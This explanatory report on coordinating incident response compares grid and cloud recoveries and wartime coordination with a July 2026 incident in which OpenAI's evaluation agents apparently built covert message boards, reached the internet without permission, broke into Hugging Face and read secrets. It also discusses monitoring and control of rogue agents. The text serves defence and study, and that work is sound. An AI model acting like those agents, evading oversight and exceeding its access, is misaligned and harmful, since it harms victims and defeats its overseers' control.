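Before the company ends the incident, it has to know its monitors would detect a surviving copy of the process. FirstEnergy's alarms were silent for an hour and a half while its lines failed. A responder can place a harmless test file on a few machines and add its fingerprint to the search. If the monitors don't report the file, an hour without alerts is not evidence that the process is gone.

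Repeated checks also help if they use different evidence. If each check has a 60% chance of detecting a surviving copy, five independent checks would all miss it about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Besides searching for the script, the company should check the account service's records of attempted log-ons and ask users whether files are still disappearing.

An incident may continue for some services after the main fault ends. AWS says its outage ended at 2:20 p.m. on 20 October, but it didn't finish restoring some customers' data warehouses until 4:05 the next morning. The incident record should therefore include a separate closing condition for each affected service.

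The coordinator can first release the monitors that were searching for copies and return them to their usual machines. The systems that could contain the failure again, such as the account service, should stay on the incident until normal traffic has returned. Each responder should remove the temporary blocks it made and record the removal.

Restoring service in stages limits the damage if the company is wrong. Suppose hidden copies survive on 100 of the 20,000 machines. If the company restored the account everywhere, the process could reach about 400 machines in the ten minutes it takes to detect it. Restoring the account on 1% of the machines first would release about one copy on average, which could reach about four machines in that time. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that this first group would contain no copy, so a stage of perhaps 10% should come next. Each stage should last longer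 than the ten-minute detection time.

Power engineers have to restore a grid piece by piece because supply and demand must match in every part. After the Iberian blackout, they started plants that need no outside electricity and built small working grids, or islands, around them. Power Peak Digest reports that some first attempts failed and some lines repeatedly disconnected, but Spain had eight islands running by 15:30. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. Digital Substation reports that the collapse took about 90 seconds, so Spain's recovery took roughly 600 times as long.

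Reconnecting also requires checking that the two sides are compatible. During the 2003 blackout, automatic equipment reconnected a line in Michigan when the two sides were 70 degrees out of phase. The task force found no evidence that this damaged nearby generators, but it suggested studying whether a relay should first compare the two sides. The invented company should likewise compare the fifth site's account records with the coordinator's before reconnecting the site.

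Operators should turn automatic responses back on last, because the unusual traffic during a recovery may look like a new failure and trigger them. AWS began relaxing its request limits at 11:23 a.m., had its virtual-machine service back to normal at 1:50 p.m., and turned automatic switching between zones back on at 2:09 p.m. It had also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the fault and add further protections before turning them back on.

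## Responding when the evidence is split between organisations

The invented company can read the logs at all ten of its sites and suspend any account. When a failure reaches another organisation, responders on each side can read logs and suspend accounts only on their own systems, and they may not know that the other side has noticed anything. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each company held part of the evidence, and they didn't compare it until a week after the intrusion ended.

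### The handovers of July 2026

The first warnings were inside OpenAI, where one team noticed in late May that an agent was using an internal software store as a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The on-call staff who handled the 27 June alert also knew about the board. But OpenAI reports that the leaders of its incident response did not know about it on 5 July, when heavy agent activity had made the store unavailable and set off another alert. Responders found that someone had taken over the server, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon the agents had a new message board.

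A leader who knew that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages might have kept the evaluations stopped. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An incident record that staff could search by the name of the affected system would have helped, because all three groups were looking at the same software store.

Hugging Face's response was also delayed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's technical timeline of 27 July, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (all times are UTC). The count includes the agents' earlier work on other companies' systems, and OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The agents first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action came about 46 hours later,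 after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that software using a language model to sort security signals detected the compromise by correlating several of them. The company has since changed its alerts so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that, for some of the 46 hours, the software had found something but no person had responded. But the disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert or any severity rating, so it's unclear whether the software rated the signals too low to page anyone.

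Hugging Face published that disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity, but the companies didn't connect this activity with Hugging Face until 20 July.

| What had to reach someone else | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
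| Warning signs, from an OpenAI team to the leaders of its response | Late May to 5 July | About 40 days, and the leaders still did not know |
| A software vulnerability, from OpenAI to the store's maker, JFrog | 5 to 6 July | 1 day |
| News of the intrusion, from Hugging Face to the public | 13 to 16 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's enquiry as a customer | 16 to 17 July | 1 day |
| The evidence that linked the two investigations | 17 to 20 July | 3 days |
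| OpenAI's alert, to the people who began stopping the evaluation | 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
| News of OpenAI's part, from OpenAI to the public | 20 to 21 July | 1 day |

The longest delay was between two groups in the same company, where neither law nor rivalry was an obstacle, while one of the shortest was between two separate companies, OpenAI and JFrog. Software companies have a routine for reporting vulnerabilities, in which the finder contacts the maker privately and the maker prepares a fix. They have no comparable routine for telling another company that their own AI agents may be the intruder it is looking for.

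### How the two investigations met

On 17 July the companies were already in contact, but neither had given the other anything to search for. Hugging Face said in its notice that a group of AI agents was involved, apparently built on software for security research, and that it did not know which model they used. OpenAI was running security evaluations with AI agents at the time, so someone who knew about both might have asked whether they were connected. But the notice included no hostname, account name or file fingerprint for OpenAI to look for in its logs.

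The decisive evidence was on a service that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face ran. From 9 to 13 July, the agents had stored files in a user's account at a storage provider, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from that account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and reported that it had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's software store in its investigation.

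The three matches differ in strength. Some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them. The credentials alone led OpenAI to conclude only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname and the storage account were better evidence, since an unrelated intruder was unlikely to have used both. OpenAI could also have lost the link if its responders had rushed the cleanup and deleted the files in the storage account without keeping copies, because they would not have found the credentials there.

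An earlier match might have protected OpenAI, but not Hugging Face, which had cut off the agents on 13 July. On 19 July, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool. If the companies had compared evidence on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation before the agents read these secrets. That depends on whether Hugging Face had found the hostname by then.

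OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the intrusion. On 29 July it found another copy still in light use and shut that down too. A company that tells a victim "we have stopped it" should therefore say which systems it has checked.

### Why organisations share late

Companies have good reasons to hesitate, because an early statement may be wrong and someone may later use it against them in court. OpenAI worked with outside lawyers, who had help from experts including the security company CrowdStrike. Hiring investigators through lawyers can help keep their findings confidential in a lawsuit. But OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, so there is little sign that legal caution caused the delay between the two companies. It seems to have mattered more that they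 didn't know they were dealing with the same incident.

Legal reporting duties would not have brought the two companies' evidence together sooner. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Counted from the last recorded action at Hugging Face, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 28 July, eight days after the companies made the connection themselves. An intrusion that injured nobody might not qualify, since most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only under further conditions. A report to a state office also doesn't reach the victim unless someone there passes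 it on.

Privacy is a harder problem, because logs may contain customers' data and working credentials. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection* (Mohale, 2026) cites US rules on health records and the electricity grid as reasons hospitals and utilities can't exchange raw logs. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because an outsider may still work out who the remaining details describe.

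Sharing a warning also costs the sender more than the sender gains. Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that companies underinvest in coordination because the benefits are spread among many while the costs fall on a few. Suppose a warning costs the sender $100,000 in legal fees and lost business but saves each of ten other firms $30,000. The group gains $200,000 overall, but the sender has no financial reason to issue the warning. Rivalry makes this worse, because some of the ten may be competitors who would use the admission to win the sender's customers.

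An organisation willing to share evidence may still not know what to send or to whom. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an AI incident may be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and developers who build on a model, so no single organisation can see them all. They also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. OpenAI had no shared contact for incidents, so it reached Hugging Face through an ordinary customer relationship and asked the kind of question a customer would ask.

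Hugging Face also had trouble using commercial AI models to analyse the intrusion. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers. It reports that the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and that no stolen credentials left its systems in the process. Responders should prepare such a model or arrange access with a provider before an incident, because they will have little time to do either once an intrusion is under way.

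### What is safe to share early

A company can start by sharing details that reveal little but let another organisation check its own records, rather than sending all its logs or nothing.

| What to send | When | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "We have an incident that may involve you", with a contact | Once there is credible evidence | A false alarm |
| Fingerprints of stolen tokens and malicious files | Within minutes | An intruder learns what responders have found, if the list leaks |
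| Hostnames and account names | Within minutes, to their owner only | Wrongly accusing the owner |
| Raw logs | After review, under an agreement | Exposing customers' data |

Two companies can check whether they have both seen the same token, the random string that a program uses to log on, by each calculating its fingerprint and comparing the results, without revealing the token. A token of 30 random letters and digits has more than 10⁵³ possible values, so nobody can recover it from its fingerprint by trying them all. From 10 July, the agents had posted Hugging Face credentials on the message board inside OpenAI's store. If Hugging Face had sent OpenAI fingerprints of its stolen tokens, a program that checked the store's contents against them might have found a match.

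Fingerprints don't protect information that someone can guess. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older but still common internet address system. A computer that calculates a billion fingerprints a second could try them all in about four seconds and find the address that matches. Many usernames can be guessed in the same way. Mixing a secret key into the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but every member of the group that holds the key could still do it.

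Early messages also need careful wording. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that "no unauthorised package shipped" doesn't mean the intruder couldn't have changed one. He considers Hugging Face's first notice appropriately cautious because it reported the access the company had confirmed and left open the effect on customers and partners. If Hugging Face had waited for the fuller account, which came eleven days later, OpenAI wouldn't have known on 20 July whom to ask about a recent intrusion, although the credentials would still have pointed to Hugging Face.

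The faster an incident moves, the less review a warning can go through. Suppose the invented company's clean-up process starts logging on to a supplier's machines, and the number affected still doubles every five minutes. A two-hour legal review would allow 24 doublings, enough to reach every machine at both firms. The same review would have been tolerable in the July incident, which lasted days. For fast failures, the company's lawyers should approve a short list of details in advance. The monitors then have standing authority to send those details, just as they do to slow down an account.

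### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies issued guidance for incidents in which AI systems act without instruction. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which is responsible for the security of civilian networks and infrastructure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

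The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, and a near miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. As late as May, *AI Incident Response* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, still presented definitions as proposals. Agreed terms would have helped OpenAI, whose team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. Under them, this would probably have counted as an incident in its own right, even though no other company had yet reported harm.

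The definition is less useful to a victim. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't qualify. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes uninstructed incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents by noting that the AI system is the source and not the target. On 16 July, Hugging Face could see what the agents had done, but only OpenAI could find out whether anyone had told them to do it. A victim should therefore be able to report "AI agents are attacking us" without first deciding which kind of incident it is.

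The practice most relevant to July is to create channels for reports from affected third parties. Through such a channel, Hugging Face could have sent OpenAI's hostname directly to people able to stop an evaluation. The last three practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should meet any legal duty to report to CISA, share details of incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

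The guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. He has a point about the audience, but the inbound channels and the practice on affected parties would help victims if developers adopted them, which they are not obliged to do.

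The agencies also leave shared severity scores to future work and, for now, ask each organisation to set its own. Two companies could therefore rate the same incident differently, and the one that rated it lower might not treat the other's message as urgent. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes a similar weakness in rules for escalating incidents between countries, which fail if the definitions are unclear or the deciding body can't get the data. The paper found definitions especially weak for loss of control over AI systems, the category closest to what happened in July.

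### Containment across sectors in seconds

Some researchers want software to match evidence across organisations. Mohale's design, from May 2026, looks for attacks that affect several sectors at once, such as hospitals and electricity companies. Each sector keeps its own logs and replaces usernames and internet addresses with fingerprints before comparing them with those from other sectors. One rule links more than five failed log-ons in an identity system to a later command that changes a utility's control equipment, if both involve the same fingerprints and occur within 15 minutes. Simple filters discard up to 99.8% of events before this comparison. At 500,000 events a second, that could leave about 1,000 a second to examine.

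When a rule finds a match, the sector stores the evidence locally and sends the other sectors only an identifier, which authorised systems can use to request specific facts. The term for this in the design is a claim check, because the identifier works like a cloakroom ticket. A program then checks how risky the proposed action is and signs an order, such as one to cut off part of a network or revoke a credential.

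The design also handles organisations whose data arrives late. Suppose a hospital's connection fails at 12:02. Software that requires complete data can't safely examine anything after 12:02 until the hospital reconnects, so by 12:10 it is eight minutes behind for every organisation. Mohale instead uses past delays to estimate when 95% of the data should have arrived, then proceeds without the rest. According to the paper, this keeps detection less than two seconds behind.

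The time to containment is longer than that two-second figure. Mohale puts it at 12 to 20 seconds from start to finish, including under 7 seconds of processing. Even 20 seconds would add less than 5% to the number of machines affected by the clean-up process. But the test used a prototype and a simulated attack on state, healthcare and utility networks, so no real hospital had to accept an order that began with evidence from another organisation.

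Carrying on with 95% of the data also has risks. If an attack leaves one crucial event in each of two sectors, and each event has an independent 5% chance of arriving late, the software will lack at least one of them about 10% of the time when it first checks the data. If it acts on an incomplete record and the missing data later shows that nothing was wrong, it can correct the record, but it can't undo the disruption to a hospital that has already lost its connection.

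In July, faster software would have saved little time unless OpenAI and Hugging Face had already joined the same system. The design assumes that its members have agreed on a data format, a shared messaging service run by CISA, a set of rules and the authority to act on them. The two companies lacked these agreements, and the delays between them lasted days.

### Why someone has to coordinate

In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the AI agents of 2026 with people who improvise ways to communicate during disasters. He argues that a group may coordinate well while believing something false, and that neither good coordination nor accurate beliefs ensure that it stays within its authority. The agents in the July incident organised themselves around the belief that an automated scorer would inspect their records for cheating. Some used digital signatures to verify who had sent a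 message, but the belief was still wrong.

Simon worked only from published accounts, and the comparison between AI agents and people may not hold in every respect. But the distinction also applies to defenders. Hugging Face suggested in its first notice that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open model. The agents mostly used an unreleased OpenAI research model. If twenty companies had received that notice and searched only for those two possibilities, they could have shared their results promptly and still searched for the wrong models.

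Crowds sometimes correct such mistakes, but only when people can check the claims. Simon recalls his earlier study of WhatsApp messages after a kidnapping in Israel, when a military gag order kept official information from the public. Unverified claims spread faster than people could check them, and no authority corrected them. This supports having one body maintain the shared incident record, mark confirmed claims, and send corrections to everyone who received the original claim.

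A central body also makes it easier to find the right contact. Fifty organisations would need 1,225 arrangements (50 × 49 / 2) to set up a separate channel between every pair, but only 50 with one coordinating body. The body could compare fingerprints without needing the raw logs, tell two organisations that they hold the same one, and let them decide what else to exchange. But it would be an attractive target for intruders, and organisations would need a way to contact each other directly if it failed.

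The coordinating body doesn't need the power to shut down a company's systems. The UK's planned Cyber Shield would leave each organisation in control of its own AI agents, but the organisations would still have to agree on which questions another member's agent may ask and how quickly the organisation receiving them must answer. Otherwise, two agents could verify each other's identities without exchanging anything that would reveal a common incident.

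Mengesha suggests that organisations tell each other in advance how they will respond to particular signals, drawing on arrangements in nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. For example, an AI developer could promise to search its logs within ten minutes if another company reports the developer's hostname in an intrusion, and to pause any related evaluation until it has an answer. OpenAI already has a similar commitment, its 30-minute rule, for alerts from its own monitors. Extending the rule to credible outside reports would let a company like Hugging Face start the 30-minute deadline.

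## Which military precedents fit and which do not

Armed forces have spent more than a century getting many units to act on one unit's sighting, often with only minutes to respond. A company planning how its monitors should cooperate can ask of each case what the units shared, how late the information arrived, who decided, how they chose the responders, and how the arrangement failed. The failures are better evidence than the successes, because a victory has many causes and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the failures almost second by second.

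### One filtered picture in 1940

In the summer of 1940, RAF Fighter Command had to direct a limited number of fighters against German raids on Britain. Its head, Hugh Dowding, had built a reporting system around coastal radar stations and the Observer Corps. The radar stations detected aircraft over the sea, and the Corps's volunteers tracked them by eye and ear once they crossed the coast.

Radar operators telephoned their readings to a filter room at the command's headquarters near London. Neighbouring stations often detected the same raid but put it in different places, because their radars measured distance much better than direction. The filter room's staff drew the distances from two stations as arcs on a map and took the point where the arcs crossed as the raid's position. They gave the raid one number, labelled it hostile, friendly or "X" for unidentified, and passed the result to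 the operations rooms. Without this step, a controller might have sent three squadrons after three reports of one raid.

Filtering took time. A common estimate is that about four minutes passed between a radar detection and a marker appearing on a controller's table, though telephoning and plotting accounted for part of that. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 13 miles in four minutes. Plotters used coloured markers that matched the five-minute segments of a wall clock, so stale reports stood out. An incident record should likewise show the age of every entry.

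Software can filter much faster. If it takes ten seconds to merge the forty alerts about the clean-up process into one record, about 2% more machines will be affected. But Slammer infections more than doubled every ten seconds in the worm's first minute, so mild actions against a fast failure shouldn't wait for the filter.

Dowding's system also assigned each decision in advance to the person who would have the best information for it. A group controller chose which squadrons to send, a sector controller steered them by radio, and the squadron's leader took over once he could see the enemy.

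Early in the war, the system reacted to its own fighters. On 6 September 1939, controllers sent up fighters to investigate a false report of unidentified aircraft. Plotters took some of these fighters for more raiders, so more fighters took off, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes and killed a pilot. Accounts differ about the original error. The incident gave the RAF a strong reason to speed up installation of IFF (identification friend or foe), a device that answers a radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly.

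The company's responders could cause similar confusion, because a hundred monitors searching for a script look much like an intruder hunting for files. If each search carries the incident's identifier and a digital signature, other monitors can recognise it and not raise an alert.

### Many guns, one target

In the 1930s, the US Army's Field Artillery School developed the fire direction centre, which lets artillery concentrate fire on a target without moving the guns. The centre takes a forward observer's report of the target and works out the aim for every battery in range, so the observer doesn't need to know where the guns are and the gunners don't need to see the target.

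British gunners in North Africa began using time-on-target fire in 1941 and 1942. Soldiers take cover within seconds of the first explosion, so shells do the most harm if they all land together. Each battery sets its firing time by subtracting its shells' flight time from an agreed impact time. For shells to land at 14:00:00, three batteries with flight times of 20, 31 and 44 seconds fire at 13:59:40, 13:59:29 and 13:59:16.

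The batteries need accurate clocks and an order that arrives in time, but they don't need to communicate with each other. If an order is lost, one battery doesn't fire, but the others still do. The two generals problem does not arise, because the attack can still succeed without one battery.

A company could use the same method against an intruder who holds ten stolen credentials. If it revokes them 30 seconds apart, the intruder has four and a half minutes after losing the first credential to use the last one to create more. If ten account services with synchronised clocks all revoke them at 02:20:00, the intruder has almost no time to do this. For the clean-up process, waiting for an agreed moment would only add delay, since there is nobody to surprise.

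The weakness is that one wrong map reference sends every gun's shells to the same wrong place. Fire direction centres therefore repeat the observer's message back, and an observer can correct the aim with shots from one gun before the others fire, although those shots may warn the target. In the US Army, anyone who sees a danger may call "check firing", which stops the guns at once. The company could similarly suspend the account on one machine before suspending it everywhere, and let any monitor halt an action that only the coordinator can start.

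### What the wolf packs gave away

During the Second World War, German U-boats hunted Allied convoys in groups called wolf packs. The boats spread out in a line across a convoy's likely route. The first to find the convoy reported its position, course and speed to Karl Dönitz's headquarters ashore, then followed it and sent signals for the others to steer by. Headquarters ordered nearby boats to join, and the pack usually attacked on the surface at night. In October 1940, a small pack sank 20 of the 35 ships in convoy SC 7.

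Gathering a pack could take many hours. A boat that could make 17 knots on the surface and was 100 nautical miles behind a 9-knot convoy needed twelve and a half hours to catch up. The boat in contact with the convoy had to keep transmitting throughout. Allied shore stations, and later the escort ships, took bearings on the transmissions. An escort could then run along the bearing and force the boat to dive. A submerged U-boat was usually too slow to keep up, so the rest of the pack might lose its only source of information. Allied codebreakers could also read many of the orders, except during most of 1942, which let the Allies route convoys around the waiting lines.

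In May 1943 Germany lost about forty U-boats, and Dönitz withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic. Radio traffic was only one reason, since the Allies also had better radar, more escorts and more aircraft. Radio silence would not have solved the problem, because the boats needed radio to gather.

An intruder inside a company may be able to read the responders' messages, so the responders need a separate channel. Encryption hides what the messages contain but not how many there are, and a sudden rise in traffic may warn the intruder. Monitors can avoid this by always sending messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals and putting alerts inside them. If each of the 1,000 monitors sent one message every two seconds, an alert would wait one second on average, and the hub would be busy half the time.

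### Why concentration wins battles but may not end an incident

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester gave a mathematical argument for concentrating force. Suppose forces of size A and B can each aim at any enemy unit. Each unit of A destroys α enemies a minute and each unit of B destroys β. The equations are:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Dividing one by the other gives αA dA = βB dB, so αA² − βB² stays constant during the fight. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength depends on the square of its size. If 1,000 units fight 1,000 equally effective enemies who arrive in two groups of 500, one after the other, they destroy both groups, with 866 units left after the first fight (√(1,000² − 500²)) and 707 after the second.

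When units aim at individual targets, a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire across more targets. The second advantage disappears when units fire into an area without aiming, because a larger force then gives the enemy more to hit. This makes strength proportional to size, so splitting the force makes no difference.

In 1940, RAF commanders disagreed about whether to concentrate their fighters. Trafford Leigh-Mallory favoured a "Big Wing" of three to five squadrons, while Keith Park, whose group defended south-east England, mostly sent squadrons singly or in pairs to reach the raiders before they bombed. The Big Wing took time to assemble and often arrived late. Lanchester's equations omit that delay. In 1954, J. H. Engel matched the equations to the fighting on Iwo Jima, but studies of other battles have found a poorer fit.

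The square law doesn't apply when one correct fix ends the incident. Once the account service suspends the clean-up process's account, a second suspension adds nothing. More responders help only if the fix is unknown and the responders can search for it in parallel.

Suppose one searcher finds the fix at random after an hour on average, and searchers work independently. Ten searchers then take six minutes on average, and a hundred take 36 seconds. If the failure doubles every five minutes, its average growth during the search is nλ/(nλ − b), where n is the number of searchers, λ is each one's rate of success and b is the failure's growth rate. The failure grows 5.9-fold on average with ten searchers, 1.7-fold with 20, 1.3-fold with 40 and 1.1-fold with 100. With eight or fewer, rare long searches make the average infinite, and only the size of the company limits the damage.

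The company therefore needs enough searchers to get ahead of the failure, but each additional one soon adds little. The calculation also assumes that the searchers work in different ways, which copies of one AI model may not do.

Concentrating responders still matters if they have to clean machines one at a time. If 15 machines are affected and each responder cleans one every four minutes, it takes nine responders to keep up with the spread. Five minutes later it takes 17. The square law doesn't apply because the responders suffer no losses, but sending enough of them early helps for a similar reason.

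The square law could apply if the failure can disable responders. Suppose 300 rogue AI agents and the company's 1,000 monitors can shut each other down at equal rates, and any one can reach any other. If the company sent its monitors in groups of 100, it would lose 900 of them before the last agent stopped. If it sent all 1,000 at once, it would lose about 46. Most failures, including the clean-up process, do not resemble this.

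### Sharing measurements instead of conclusions

Older data links between ships and aircraft mainly carry tracks, which are each sender's conclusions about where a detected aircraft is and where it is heading. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which entered service in the 1990s, sends the radar measurements themselves, and every ship runs the same calculation on the pooled data. The result can be precise enough for a ship to fire at a target that only another ship's radar can detect.

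Pooling helps because each radar's position error is larger in some directions than in others, and radars in different places can correct each other. Suppose a ship's radar measures distance to within 20 metres and direction to within 0.2 degrees. At 50 kilometres, the error in direction could put the aircraft's position about 175 metres off to the side. If another ship observes the same aircraft at right angles to the first, its distance measurement corrects that sideways error, and the combined position is accurate to about 20 metres in both directions. Dowding's filter room used much the same geometry, with arcs drawn on a map.

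The method depends on knowing each ship's exact position and heading. A half-degree heading error shifts a ship's measurements by about 436 metres at 50 kilometres, which could make one aircraft appear as two tracks. Ships correct this by comparing their measurements of the same aircraft. Software has been harder to get right. In 1998, faults in combining CEC with the ships' combat systems kept two cruisers, USS Hue City and USS Vicksburg, from deploying as planned.

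Monitors can pool some evidence this way, such as times, accounts and file fingerprints, provided their clocks agree. Suspicion scores of 80 from one monitor and 60 from another can't be combined like distances, because the numbers may mean different things. An accurate track also doesn't show what an aircraft is, and the ships' crews in the next case had an accurate track of the aircraft they misidentified.

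### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily, stayed in its air corridor and transmitted only a civilian identification code, although the crew believed an F-14 fighter was diving at them.

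The mistake began when an operator pointed his identification equipment at the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered the challenge. The operator attributed that aircraft's code to the airliner and announced an F-14. The local rules also labelled every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", whereas Dowding's filter room could leave a raid marked "X".

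The airliner's track number then changed. Vincennes's computer had first reported it as 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Vincennes's computer matched the two reports, kept 4131 and sent the other ships a message to drop 4474. About three minutes later, 4474 reappeared on the data link as the number of a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away.

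Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account by the head of the US Navy's history office, reports that the captain asked about the airliner by its old number, 4474, which now referred to a distant aircraft. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the distant aircraft. The official investigators concluded that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this doesn't rule out a mix-up over 4474. Two details fit Cox's account, though they don't prove it. The investigators' timeline records that, after 4474 had been reassigned, an operator called it up for five seconds while the distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The crew's later report also gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it had been flying at about 380.

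The investigators offered other explanations for the false reports of descent, including stress and an operator confusing distance with altitude. One senior officer thought the last of these reports might have been pivotal, while another doubted that it would have been decisive by itself.

The crew could have checked the aircraft's altitude on the console in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser, though the large screens couldn't show it. The adviser was also handling radio reports about both the air and the surface battle, and he accepted what two operators told him: "I had no reason to doubt them." Three others supported the report of descent, though it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently. The internal voice channel was so busy that people had trouble getting information across, and the operator who believed the aircraft was descending used every gap to repeat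 it. The admiral who approved the engagement couldn't verify the information in the time available, so his approval added no evidence.

Cox writes that the captain of another ship, Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not report this because he assumed that Vincennes's more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture. A 1993 case study from the U.S. Naval Institute likewise describes his view that track 4131 hadn't behaved like a combat aircraft. Two crew members on Sides said they had told an officer that it was a civilian flight, but the officer didn't remember hearing this. On Vincennes, an officer stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgment.

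The captain decided about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. Asking Sides a question like "What do you think 4131 is?" would have taken a few seconds. Vincennes had just taken tactical control of Sides, which may have made the crew of Sides less likely to volunteer a contrary view.

### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US crews operating the Patriot missile-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In one case, the battery had poor links to information about the wider situation. In the other, two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake.

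On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

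The Tornado didn't answer the battery's IFF challenge, most likely because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see. US officials attributed the misidentification to this fault, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the fault among eight contributory factors. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, although it could have been limited to those Iraq might have. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though a power failure might have disabled that too.

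On 2 April, a Patriot battery in central Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also identified the aircraft as a missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), this agreement made all the operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The operators needed evidence from something other than another Patriot, such as a radar aircraft or the Navy's flight plans, so better links between the batteries would not have helped.

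The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked the communication links and shared design they needed to match their tracks, and wrote that a battery "can be very much alone". The crew of a US aircraft also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

Real targets were very rare. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If only one sortie in 10,000 had led to a mistaken engagement, crews would have engaged about four friendly aircraft, or roughly three in ten of all engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the actual share at 18%, which matches two aircraft in eleven engagements.

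An aircraft's silence is also weak evidence that it is hostile in these conditions. If 95% of hostile objects and 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer a challenge, silence is 19 times as likely from a hostile object. But with 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, a silent object is still about 210 times as likely to be friendly. The rest of the evidence has to come from the flight path, and the Tornado's happened to match the computer's broad description of a missile.

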